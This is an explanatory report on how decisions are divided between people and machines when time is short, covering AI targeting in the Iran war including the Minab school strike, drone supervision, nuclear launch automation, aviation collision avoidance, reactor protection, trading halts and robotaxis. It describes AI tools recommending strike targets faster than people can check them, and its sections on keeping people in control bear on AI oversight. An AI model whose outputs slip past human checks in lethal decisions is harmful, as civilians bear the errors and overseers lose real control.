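Most decisions about what to strike are slower. Analysts collect images and intercepted messages, propose targets, check them against lists of protected sites, and match them with weapons. A commander then approves the result. This used to take hours or days, but AI tools can now do parts of it in seconds.

The case for speed comes from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat in which the side that completes the cycle faster gains an advantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges attention to the risks of autonomous weapons, accepts that AI can shorten the cycle enough to affect tactical outcomes. The benefit is clearest against targets such as mobile missile launchers, which may move before analysts finish discussing them.

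The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, brings this work into one program. In a demonstration described by ABC17 News, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed it identifying possible targets and moving them into a queue for leaders to consider. He said the work had previously been spread over eight or nine systems.

Agent Network, launched in June 2026, is meant to go further, with AI agents that give a commander options "within seconds" and without being asked, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon is developing it with its commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and with Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra. The announcement rules out letting the system select or strike targets by itself.

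That is a statement of intent by the organisation buying the system, and it leaves open how the commander is to check the options. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence does not by itself amount to oversight. There may also be many agents to track. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official not directly involved in the programme described enthusiasm for letting staff build their own agents, but expected governing all of them to be nearly impossible.

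### Targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large test of these tools. It is not in dispute that American forces used them, but the scale is less certain. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI helped his staff sift data in seconds and that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relying on earlier press reports, states that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to those reports, Anthropic's model Claude, used within Maven, produced the suggestions.

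On that first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 100 schoolchildren died, according to the conflict research group Airwars, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a total of at least 175 dead. Two US officials told The Intercept that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The Washington Post (2026) reported the same finding from other sources, and also reported that there was probably an intelligence error about the target. Five months later, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

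What went wrong is therefore known only through leaks:

- An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.
- Investigators found that the targeting staff had missed a note from an analyst who saw changes at the site years earlier, and that the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. This comes from a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.
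- Senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, according to three people who spoke to CNN, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- An unreleased Pentagon review lists overreliance on AI among several causes, along with outdated satellite images and staff cuts. This is the weakest link in the chain of reports: a Bloomberg investigation, retold by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter whose headline goes well beyond the finding it describes.

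Because the review is unpublished, nobody outside it can confirm whether an AI tool proposed the school as a target. The military may not always know either. When Airwars asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, a US spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI. A senior official had earlier said that AI targeting played a part in those strikes. Without records of what the machine contributed, investigators can't tell whether an error lay in its recommendation or in the human approval.

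Minab also allowed a different division of work from a missile attack on a ship, because a school doesn't move. If the leaked accounts are right, people had years to intervene, and the deadline came from the pace of the campaign, not from the enemy. AI might have prevented the reported failures or repeated them. An agent that searches every database might have found the analyst's note. But a tool that draws on the same outdated records would have proposed the same building more quickly, and an officer who checked the proposal against those records would have found that they agreed.

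### Targets faster than people can check them

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control when AI identifies and recommends targets, because the same tools leave less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that their concern extended beyond weapons that fire by themselves.

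A thousand suggested targets in 24 hours is one about every 86 seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst needs two hours to check each one properly, with fresh images and a search for nearby schools and hospitals. Checking all thousand would take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. A force that speeds up the suggestions without adding analysts must strike fewer targets than are suggested, let them wait, or check each one less thoroughly. Planners can reuse checks made before a war, but the shortage remains unless checking speeds up as much as suggesting does.

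Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a critic of military AI, expects human checks on AI targeting to suffer. In an interview about the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she argues that people tend to accept AI recommendations without corroborating them. The retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the choice of targets and AI that controls it. Both can be right, since an officer who approves a target every 86 seconds makes the formal decision while the software determines nearly everything about it. The claim that commanders in Iran worked this way is an allegation, and the public evidence doesn't show how long they spent on each target or how many they rejected.

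Commanders can protect the check by requiring an officer to find one piece of recent evidence from outside the system before approving a strike. The officer will sometimes discover that a database is wrong. The search takes time, which a commander can spare more easily for a fixed building than for a launcher about to move. A single rule on speed for both targets would either rush the check on the building needlessly or risk losing the launcher.

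### One person, many drones

Drones create a similar shortage of attention. Engineers estimate how many machines one person can look after, known as "fan-out", from two quantities. If a machine can work alone for a time N and then needs a person's attention for a time A, the person can manage about

N/A + 1

machines. With nine minutes alone and one minute of attention, the answer is ten. If each visit takes three minutes because the operator has to study an image, it falls to four.

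The formula assumes that the drones request help at evenly spaced times. In combat, they are likely to request it together, because an event that triggers a request from one drone usually triggers requests from its neighbours. If all ten request a decision at once, the last waits nine minutes before the operator looks at it. Assigning an operator as many drones as they can manage on an average day can therefore leave most of them unsupervised when they meet the enemy.

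Armed forces can reduce an operator's workload by having the operator direct drones as a group. The operator assigns an area, a task and limits on the use of force, and software divides the work among the drones. This makes it possible to use many more drones. Devitt discusses Australian general Mick Ryan's forecast of task forces in which hundreds of people deploy several thousand robots. But the operator then no longer judges individual cases and goes back to setting conditions beforehand. For swarms, Devitt suggests first running many risky scenarios in simulation and using the results to decide what the swarm may do.

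US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

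The approved mission concerns supply and adoption: to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to destroy a drone than it cost. How many armed drones one person may direct, and which decisions that person must make, will depend on the rules the command and the services write for using them. If the command is judged by how many systems it fields, it will have a reason to keep the number of people per drone low.

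### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the main case in which states have said a person must decide, however little time there is. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Detecting the launch, checking the warning, gathering advisers and sending out an order to retaliate all use up part of that time. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide.

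In the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, and no other official has to agree. Officers check that the order is genuine, and crews carry it out. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile or destroy it in flight, so people can intervene only before launch. Under a policy called launch on warning, the president would launch before the attacking missiles arrive, relying completely on the sensors and the people who interpret them.

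On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported one incoming American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was false, though he later said he had been far from certain. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the system, which had only recently entered service, and ground radar had not confirmed any missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

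Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the leaders above him might also have doubted the warning, so popular accounts go too far when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war, as they often do. But if he had officially reported the attack as real, those leaders would have had only minutes to decide, during one of the tensest years of the Cold War. Petrov drew on a general idea of how a war would start, which nobody had programmed into the warning system.

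The Soviet Union soon afterwards built a system for the opposite problem, a real attack that kills the leaders before they can respond. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes this system, Perimeter, which leaders would switch on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the military command failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a fully automatic version, but Soviet leaders rejected it. Under Perimeter, leaders thus gave authorisation in advance, and the machine determined only when control passed to the duty officers. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

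Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States should build its own automated response system, using AI and decisions the president has made in advance. Faster and stealthier missiles, they wrote, may leave too little time to detect an attack, decide and give the order. An enemy that believes it can kill the president before he responds may be tempted to try, and automatic retaliation would remove that temptation. It might also calm leaders in a crisis, as supporters of Perimeter argued, since they would no longer need to launch on an uncertain warning for fear of losing the chance.

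Real attacks are so rare that even a good warning system will mostly produce false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000 and that the system gives a convincing false warning once in ten years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%. Adding a second type of sensor that wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000 raises that chance to about 91%, if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Even then, about one automatic launch in eleven would start a nuclear war by mistake. If a single fault can make both sensors wrong, the chance that the alarm is real falls back toward 1%. Nobody can measure these rates well, because no country has ever had to detect a real nuclear attack.

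Perimeter requires actual explosions, which makes a false alarm much less likely than under a rule based on satellites alone. An accident or a terrorist bomb could still cause a false alarm if communications broke down at the same time, which is one reason to leave officers in the bunker.

The case for automation also depends on how much a country loses by waiting. Missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a state that has them can retaliate hours or days after an attack. It can prepare for its president's death by naming successors and protecting its communications, without a machine that launches missiles by itself. A country with few missiles, all in known places, is under more pressure to automate. It also tends to have fewer sensors to tell a real attack from a false alarm, so the state with the strongest motive to automate is poorly equipped to do it safely.

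The United States declared in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either statement. These are political promises that inspectors cannot verify, and they differ in scope. The 2022 commitment covers people who inform the decision, as Petrov did when he assessed a missile warning in 1983. The 2024 statement covers only the decision itself, so it would allow a machine to do his job.

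## How do civilian systems divide decisions when seconds count?

Airlines, nuclear plants, stock exchanges and driverless-car companies must also decide in advance what a machine may do before a person can respond. Their problem is easier than a navy's in one respect, because usually nobody is trying to deceive their machines. Their failures are also better documented, since investigators normally publish their findings. In some of these fields, regulators have ruled that the machine's decision stands even when a trained person disagrees with it.

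### Collision commands in the air

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, called TCAS or ACAS, that works independently of air traffic control. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time left before they meet:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets seven nautical miles apart, closing at 720 knots (0.2 nautical miles a second), will be at their closest in 35 seconds. If their heights are also too close, the collision avoidance system issues a command to climb, descend or level off, which pilots call a resolution advisory. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, the advisory typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and the pilot should start to respond within five seconds. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate to give commands in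 opposite directions.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo jet with two were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both collision-avoidance systems warn of nearby traffic |
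| 43 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The systems command the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot has just begun to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The system tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tell the controller they are descending on the system's command |
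| 8 | The system tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The Tupolev's collision avoidance system had issued a command to climb, while the air traffic controller had told the crew to descend. A copilot pointed out the command to climb, but the instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest. Managers at the Swiss air traffic control service had tolerated this practice at night for years.

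The collision happened because one crew followed its machine and the other followed the controller. It probably would not have happened if both crews had followed the same authority. If both had obeyed their machines, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

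The rules at the time did not settle whether pilots should follow the machine or the controller. BFU found the international regulations incomplete and partly contradictory, and national authorities, manufacturers and airlines had interpreted them differently. Albright (2012) writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules already gave the machine priority. He also describes a near-collision in Japan 17 months earlier, when a trainee controller contradicted the machine's command to one of two airliners carrying 677 people between them. The planes missed each other by about 35 feet.

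Pilots must now follow a command from the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* also forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a command, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. A few other cockpit warnings, including those for a stall, wind shear or approaching ground, take priority over the command. The pilot in command remains responsible for avoiding a collision.

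Regulators had good reason to have pilots follow TCAS over the controller. TCAS reassesses the danger every second and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller may not know that it has issued a command. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS command 23 seconds after receiving it. By then the controller had already repeated an instruction to the Tupolev that contradicted its own TCAS command. The rule also lets each crew predict what the other will do. According to *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, a pilot who climbs when TCAS commands a descent completely defeats the coordination.

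Pilots follow the rule much less reliably than this argument requires. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined radar records of 1,176 commands in busy European airspace. Pilots had responded correctly to about 55% of them after eight seconds, according to the more forgiving of the paper's two methods, which allows for reaction time. Many of the other responses were too weak or too strong, and some were in the wrong direction. *TCAS RA not followed*, a EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots, found that pilots did not follow 15% of commands, most often because they thought they could see the other aircraft.

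It is unsafe for a pilot to ignore a collision-avoidance command because the other aircraft is in sight. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the right one may be about to move in response to a command from its own system. Pilots also get commands that seem unnecessary, often when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly toward its assigned height, but EUROCONTROL advises that they cannot reliably tell at the time whether a command is needed.

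A machine can therefore have the authority to choose an action while the person carrying it out remains the weak point. Airbus offers a function that moves the pilot from "in the loop" to "on the loop" by having the autopilot fly the command while the pilot watches. In September 2021, 31% of its A320-family aircraft and 33% of its A330s were operating with the function enabled.

### Airbus limits and Boeing overrides

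Airbus and Boeing differ on whether a pilot may push an aircraft past the safety limits programmed into its flight computers. On modern Airbus airliners, the computers normally prevent the aircraft from banking more than 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times gravity, or stalling, however hard the pilot moves the sidestick. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become harder to move as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed it.

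The Airbus design lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull back fully without judging how close the aircraft is to a stall. Boeing's design lets the pilot override the computers if they are wrong, or if overstressing the aircraft is better than hitting something. Airbus's protections also depend on the sensors, and the computers drop some of them when they detect that the sensors disagree, so pilots can lose them in the situations that are hardest to fly.

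In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising over the Indian Ocean suddenly pitched down because a system meant to prevent a stall had acted on false data about the angle of the wings to the airflow. The captain pulled back but could not immediately overrule the system, and at first the aircraft seemed not to respond. More than 100 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

Boeing's approach did not protect the crews of two 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it wrong readings. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, but it then started again, and Boeing had left it out of the crew manual. The redesigned function compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the column.

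Kahn and colleagues conclude that both companies' designs carry risk, and that manufacturers need to apply a design philosophy consistently and explain any departure from it. MCAS especially supports the second point, because the right to override is of little use to pilots who don't know what they are overriding.

### Reactor shutdown and the 30-minute rule

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors measurements such as power, pressure and temperature, and shuts the reactor down when they cross set limits. Operators can also shut it down, but the design does not rely on them to act in time. WENRA (2021), the association of Western European nuclear regulators, requires at least two different means of shutdown, one of which must be able to stop the chain reaction within four to six seconds.

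Automatic systems must then protect the plant without human help for much longer. WENRA requires that no operator action be needed for the first 30 minutes after the event that starts an accident. The British regulator, ONR, also uses about 30 minutes in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). The document quotes International Atomic Energy Agency guidance that suggests assuming at least 30 minutes for an action in the control room and 60 for one elsewhere in the plant, because someone has to travel to the equipment.

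These periods are requirements for designers. Operators may act earlier, but designers cannot normally assume in the safety analysis that they will, so the plant must survive if they do nothing. This might require a larger water tank or a pump that starts automatically. If a design does depend on an earlier action, its owners must justify it, write clear procedures and have crews practise it regularly in a full simulator.

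The delay exists mainly because operators need time to diagnose the fault. Many faults can produce similar alarms, and a crew that responds to the wrong fault can make the accident worse. Operators also need time to agree on a plan and carry it out, and regulators regard automatic systems as more reliable than people for early action. The length of the delay is a convention, and ONR allows simpler facilities to argue for a different one. For severe accidents beyond those a plant is designed to withstand, ONR expects analysts to use realistic estimates instead.

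WENRA counts the 30 minutes from the initiating event, while the British rule counts them from when operators receive an indication that protective action is needed. If operators receive no indication of a leak for the first ten minutes, the period ends 30 minutes after the leak begins under WENRA's rule and 40 minutes after it begins under the British rule. In the United States, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) gives methods for calculating and checking the time that particular actions require.

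The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 shows why early human action can be dangerous. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Two emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. Within another three minutes, operators had stopped one pump and cut back the flow from the other, because a misleading level reading led them to believe the system held too much water. Part of the core later melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the crew had left the emergency cooling on.

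Thirty minutes would not have been enough for that crew to find the fault, since they took more than two hours to close off the leaking valve. A rule against switching off the pumps would have saved the core. The British principles include a similar rule, that operators should be able to start a correct safety action but not cancel one.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) wants operators to have little chance of defeating the protection system in normal operation and foreseeable disturbances, but it also says that the system must not stop them from taking correct actions in an accident. Control systems cannot always tell a correct action from a mistaken one, so designers use simpler rules, such as preventing a crew from resetting a system until it has completed its action.

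### Trading halts and kill switches

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a report by the staff of the two federal market regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, bets on the future level of a share index. The program set its selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, passed many of the contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

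At 2:45 p.m., a computer at the Chicago exchange detected that further sales could set off a cascade and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise. But the disorder continued in the separate market for individual shares, where some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

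Economists and the exchange have disputed how much the large sale contributed. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing orders that he meant to cancel, which they said added to the pressure on prices that day. A single recovery also cannot prove that the pause caused it. It plausibly did, because even five seconds gave other traders' computers time to place new buy orders, and nobody lost much by waiting.

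American exchanges have used two kinds of automatic halt since 2013. One, the market-wide halt, stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These 15-minute halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 2010 crash was too small to trigger a halt under the rules then in force, but the same fall would trigger the 7% halt today. Exchanges halted trading under the current rule four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

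The other kind applies to a single company's shares. The exchanges calculate a band around the average price of the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for many smaller ones. If a large company's shares have averaged $50, they can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in those shares stops for five minutes. The bands are wider for low-priced shares and for many shares near the close.

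Halts can add to the disorder they are meant to stop. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted individual securities 1,278 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts triggered by price moves of 5% and 7%. The thresholds were so close that after the first halt, traders rushed to sell before a second could stop them. On the system's fourth day, the market closed for the day after less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the scheme.

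A trading halt protects the market but does little for a firm whose own software is out of control. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight order-handling servers. The order flag that activated the new code also switched on an obsolete function still present on the eighth server, which then kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million.

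The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against Knight describes 97 automated emails that pointed to the error before the market opened. Nobody had designed them as urgent alerts, and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop the orders.

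Since 2011, a US rule has required brokers to block orders that exceed set limits on credit, capital, price or size before they reach an exchange. Each firm sets its own limits. European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, which can cancel any or all of their outstanding orders at once, and to raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. A person normally has to decide to use the kill function, which can take seconds or minutes, so the automatic limits have to work until then.

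A firm also needs to decide which limits a trader can override. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed the warnings on the rest, and a program sold $1.4 billion before he cancelled the order. British regulators found that he could override the pop-up warning without scrolling through all of it. A fixed limit at a fraction of the basket's size would have stopped the entire order with almost no disruption to normal trading, since nobody at the bank ever needed to sell $189 billion of shares at once.

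### Handing back the wheel

Some cars drive themselves in limited conditions but require a person in the driver's seat to take over when asked. UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply to such cars on motorways, gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond. If the driver does not, the car begins to slow down and stop with its hazard lights on. When a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

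At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. The car can plan a handover to the driver when its map shows that a suitable stretch of road is ending, or when rain slowly gets heavier. If an object falls from a lorry 100 metres ahead, the car reaches it in under three seconds, which is too soon for a handover.

Drivers vary too much in how quickly they take back control from an automated car for one short deadline to suit them all. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. Even after touching the wheel, a driver who has been reading must still work out where the other cars are and what the problem is. Some drivers ignore the request to take over. Kahn and colleagues report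 that in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had not responded to repeated alerts to hold the wheel. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that required his constant attention.

A trained safety driver can also react too late. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and its prediction of her path. When it identified the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for a full second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

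A robotaxi company can rely even less on the people in the car, who may be sitting in the back, asleep, drunk or too young to drive. It must therefore design the car to handle every emergency itself, even if only by stopping.

Remote staff help with slower problems. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, says its cars send questions and live video to people it calls fleet response agents. An agent might tell the car that a lane is closed or suggest a path around a parked lorry. The car combines the answer with what its own sensors detect and stays in control of the steering and brakes. Driving the car directly over a mobile network would be riskier because the connection may fail and signals take time to travel. If video and commands take half a second in total, a car at 65 miles an hour travels nearly 15 metres before it begins to respond.

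Advice also depends on someone being free to give it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars reached thousands of dead traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent a request for a human agent to confirm. So many requests came in at once that some cars had to wait in the road, adding to the congestion. A person supervising many drones can also receive more requests than they can answer in time.

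### Waymo's freeway suspension

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said there was no collision and nobody was hurt. It then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

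This was Waymo's second pause in freeway rides in a year. After similar incidents in May, the company made changes and began restoring the rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo must now show regulators that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and carries passengers on ordinary streets.

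Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of those miles.

The dispute is also about what the figures measure. Crash counts leave out a car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody, even though it put road workers at risk. An average over all roads can hide a weakness on one kind of road. California passengers have been able to take freeway trips only since November 2025. Regulators can accept that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall and still conclude that they are not ready for this task.

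### Why the machine sometimes has the last word

The rules in the four fields compare as follows:

| Field | Time available | Who decides | Who may override | Failure that tested the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 15–35 seconds from command to closest approach | The collision-avoidance system chooses; the pilot usually carries it out | The pilot, if obeying would endanger the aircraft; never the controller | Überlingen, 2002 |
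| Nuclear power | Seconds to shut down; about 30 minutes before the plant may depend on operators | The protection system | Operators may add safety actions but should not cancel correct ones | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| Financial markets | Fractions of a second to minutes | Trading programs, within automatic limits and halts | Staff can use a kill function; exchanges can cancel trades | Flash crash, 2010; Knight Capital, 2012 |
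| Driverless cars | At least 10 seconds for a planned handover; none in an emergency | The car | A driver, if there is one; remote staff can only advise | Tempe, 2018; Waymo's freeway suspension, 2026 |

One explanation for the machine's authority is that the system can fall back to a safe state. This fits reactors and stock exchanges well, since both can stop. It fits aviation badly, because pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system over the air traffic controller even though an airliner cannot stop in the air.

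Stopping is not always safe. Just after shutdown, a reactor still produces about 6–7% of its full heat. At Fukushima in 2011, three cores melted after automatic shutdown because a tsunami had disabled the power for cooling. The trading firm Knight Capital still held billions of dollars in unwanted shares when its orders stopped. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

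The harm a needless action would do explains the pattern better. As with a veto, the machine can act on weaker evidence when acting wrongly does little harm compared with wrongly holding back. If failing to shut down a reactor when necessary is 10,000 times as bad as shutting it down needlessly, a 0.01% chance that shutdown is needed is enough to justify it. An unnecessary collision-avoidance command also does little harm, because it usually moves an aircraft by no more than a few hundred feet. On a warship, a needless shot may kill a friendly crew, so by the same reasoning the machine gets much less freedom.

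A narrow task may also help explain why people give a machine authority to act. A collision-avoidance system has only a few commands to choose from, and a reactor's protection system mainly has to decide whether to shut the reactor down. Engineers can check most of the situations in which such a machine will act, and the people who authorise it know roughly what they are agreeing to. This helps only if someone does the checking. MCAS had one of the narrowest tasks, and it was disastrous because it relied on a single sensor. Nor is authority limited to narrow tasks, since driverless cars hold it over one of the broadest tasks that any machine performs in public.

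A long record of data is the weakest explanation of how machines gained their authority. Reactor designers cannot wait for hundreds of accidents before deciding how a plant should respond, so they rely on calculation and equipment tests. The Überlingen collision settled the argument over collision-avoidance commands because it exposed a contradiction in the rules, which was clear without data from millions of flights. Waymo has a very large record, but California still withdrew its permission for freeways after a handful of incidents without injuries. Data matter more for correcting a rule once it is in place. For example, radar records showed how often pilots fail to follow collision-avoidance commands, which strengthens the case for letting the autopilot carry them out.

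Most of these machines also hold their authority only briefly. A controller resumes responsibility when the pilots report that the conflict is over, traders return after a five- or 15-minute halt, and reactor operators can take over once they have had time to understand the accident. A robotaxi, however, keeps its authority for the whole trip, including in situations its designers may never have listed. Nobody on board can take over, so the main check is the regulator's power to withdraw a permit. In November 2026, the regulator did so six days after the cars had driven into the closure.

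## How well do people supervise machines under time pressure?

Rules that leave the final decision with a person assume that the person will notice when the machine is wrong. In 2025 the US Air Force began comparing people and AI tools under pressure in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The published results clearly show how fast the machines are but contain little evidence of how well people check them.

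### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, and were about as accurate. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need about 50 minutes to review the roughly 300 solutions to a single problem. The tools ranked their options, so officers could choose to review just the top few, but they then had to trust the ranking.

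Officials gave different figures for the gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, put it at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said the software took about eight seconds and the crews 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. He also warned that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software matching a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. One company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time, though Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

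DASH-3, in September 2025, covered whole plans, such as a bomber's route and the jammers and tankers that should support it. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%, as Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

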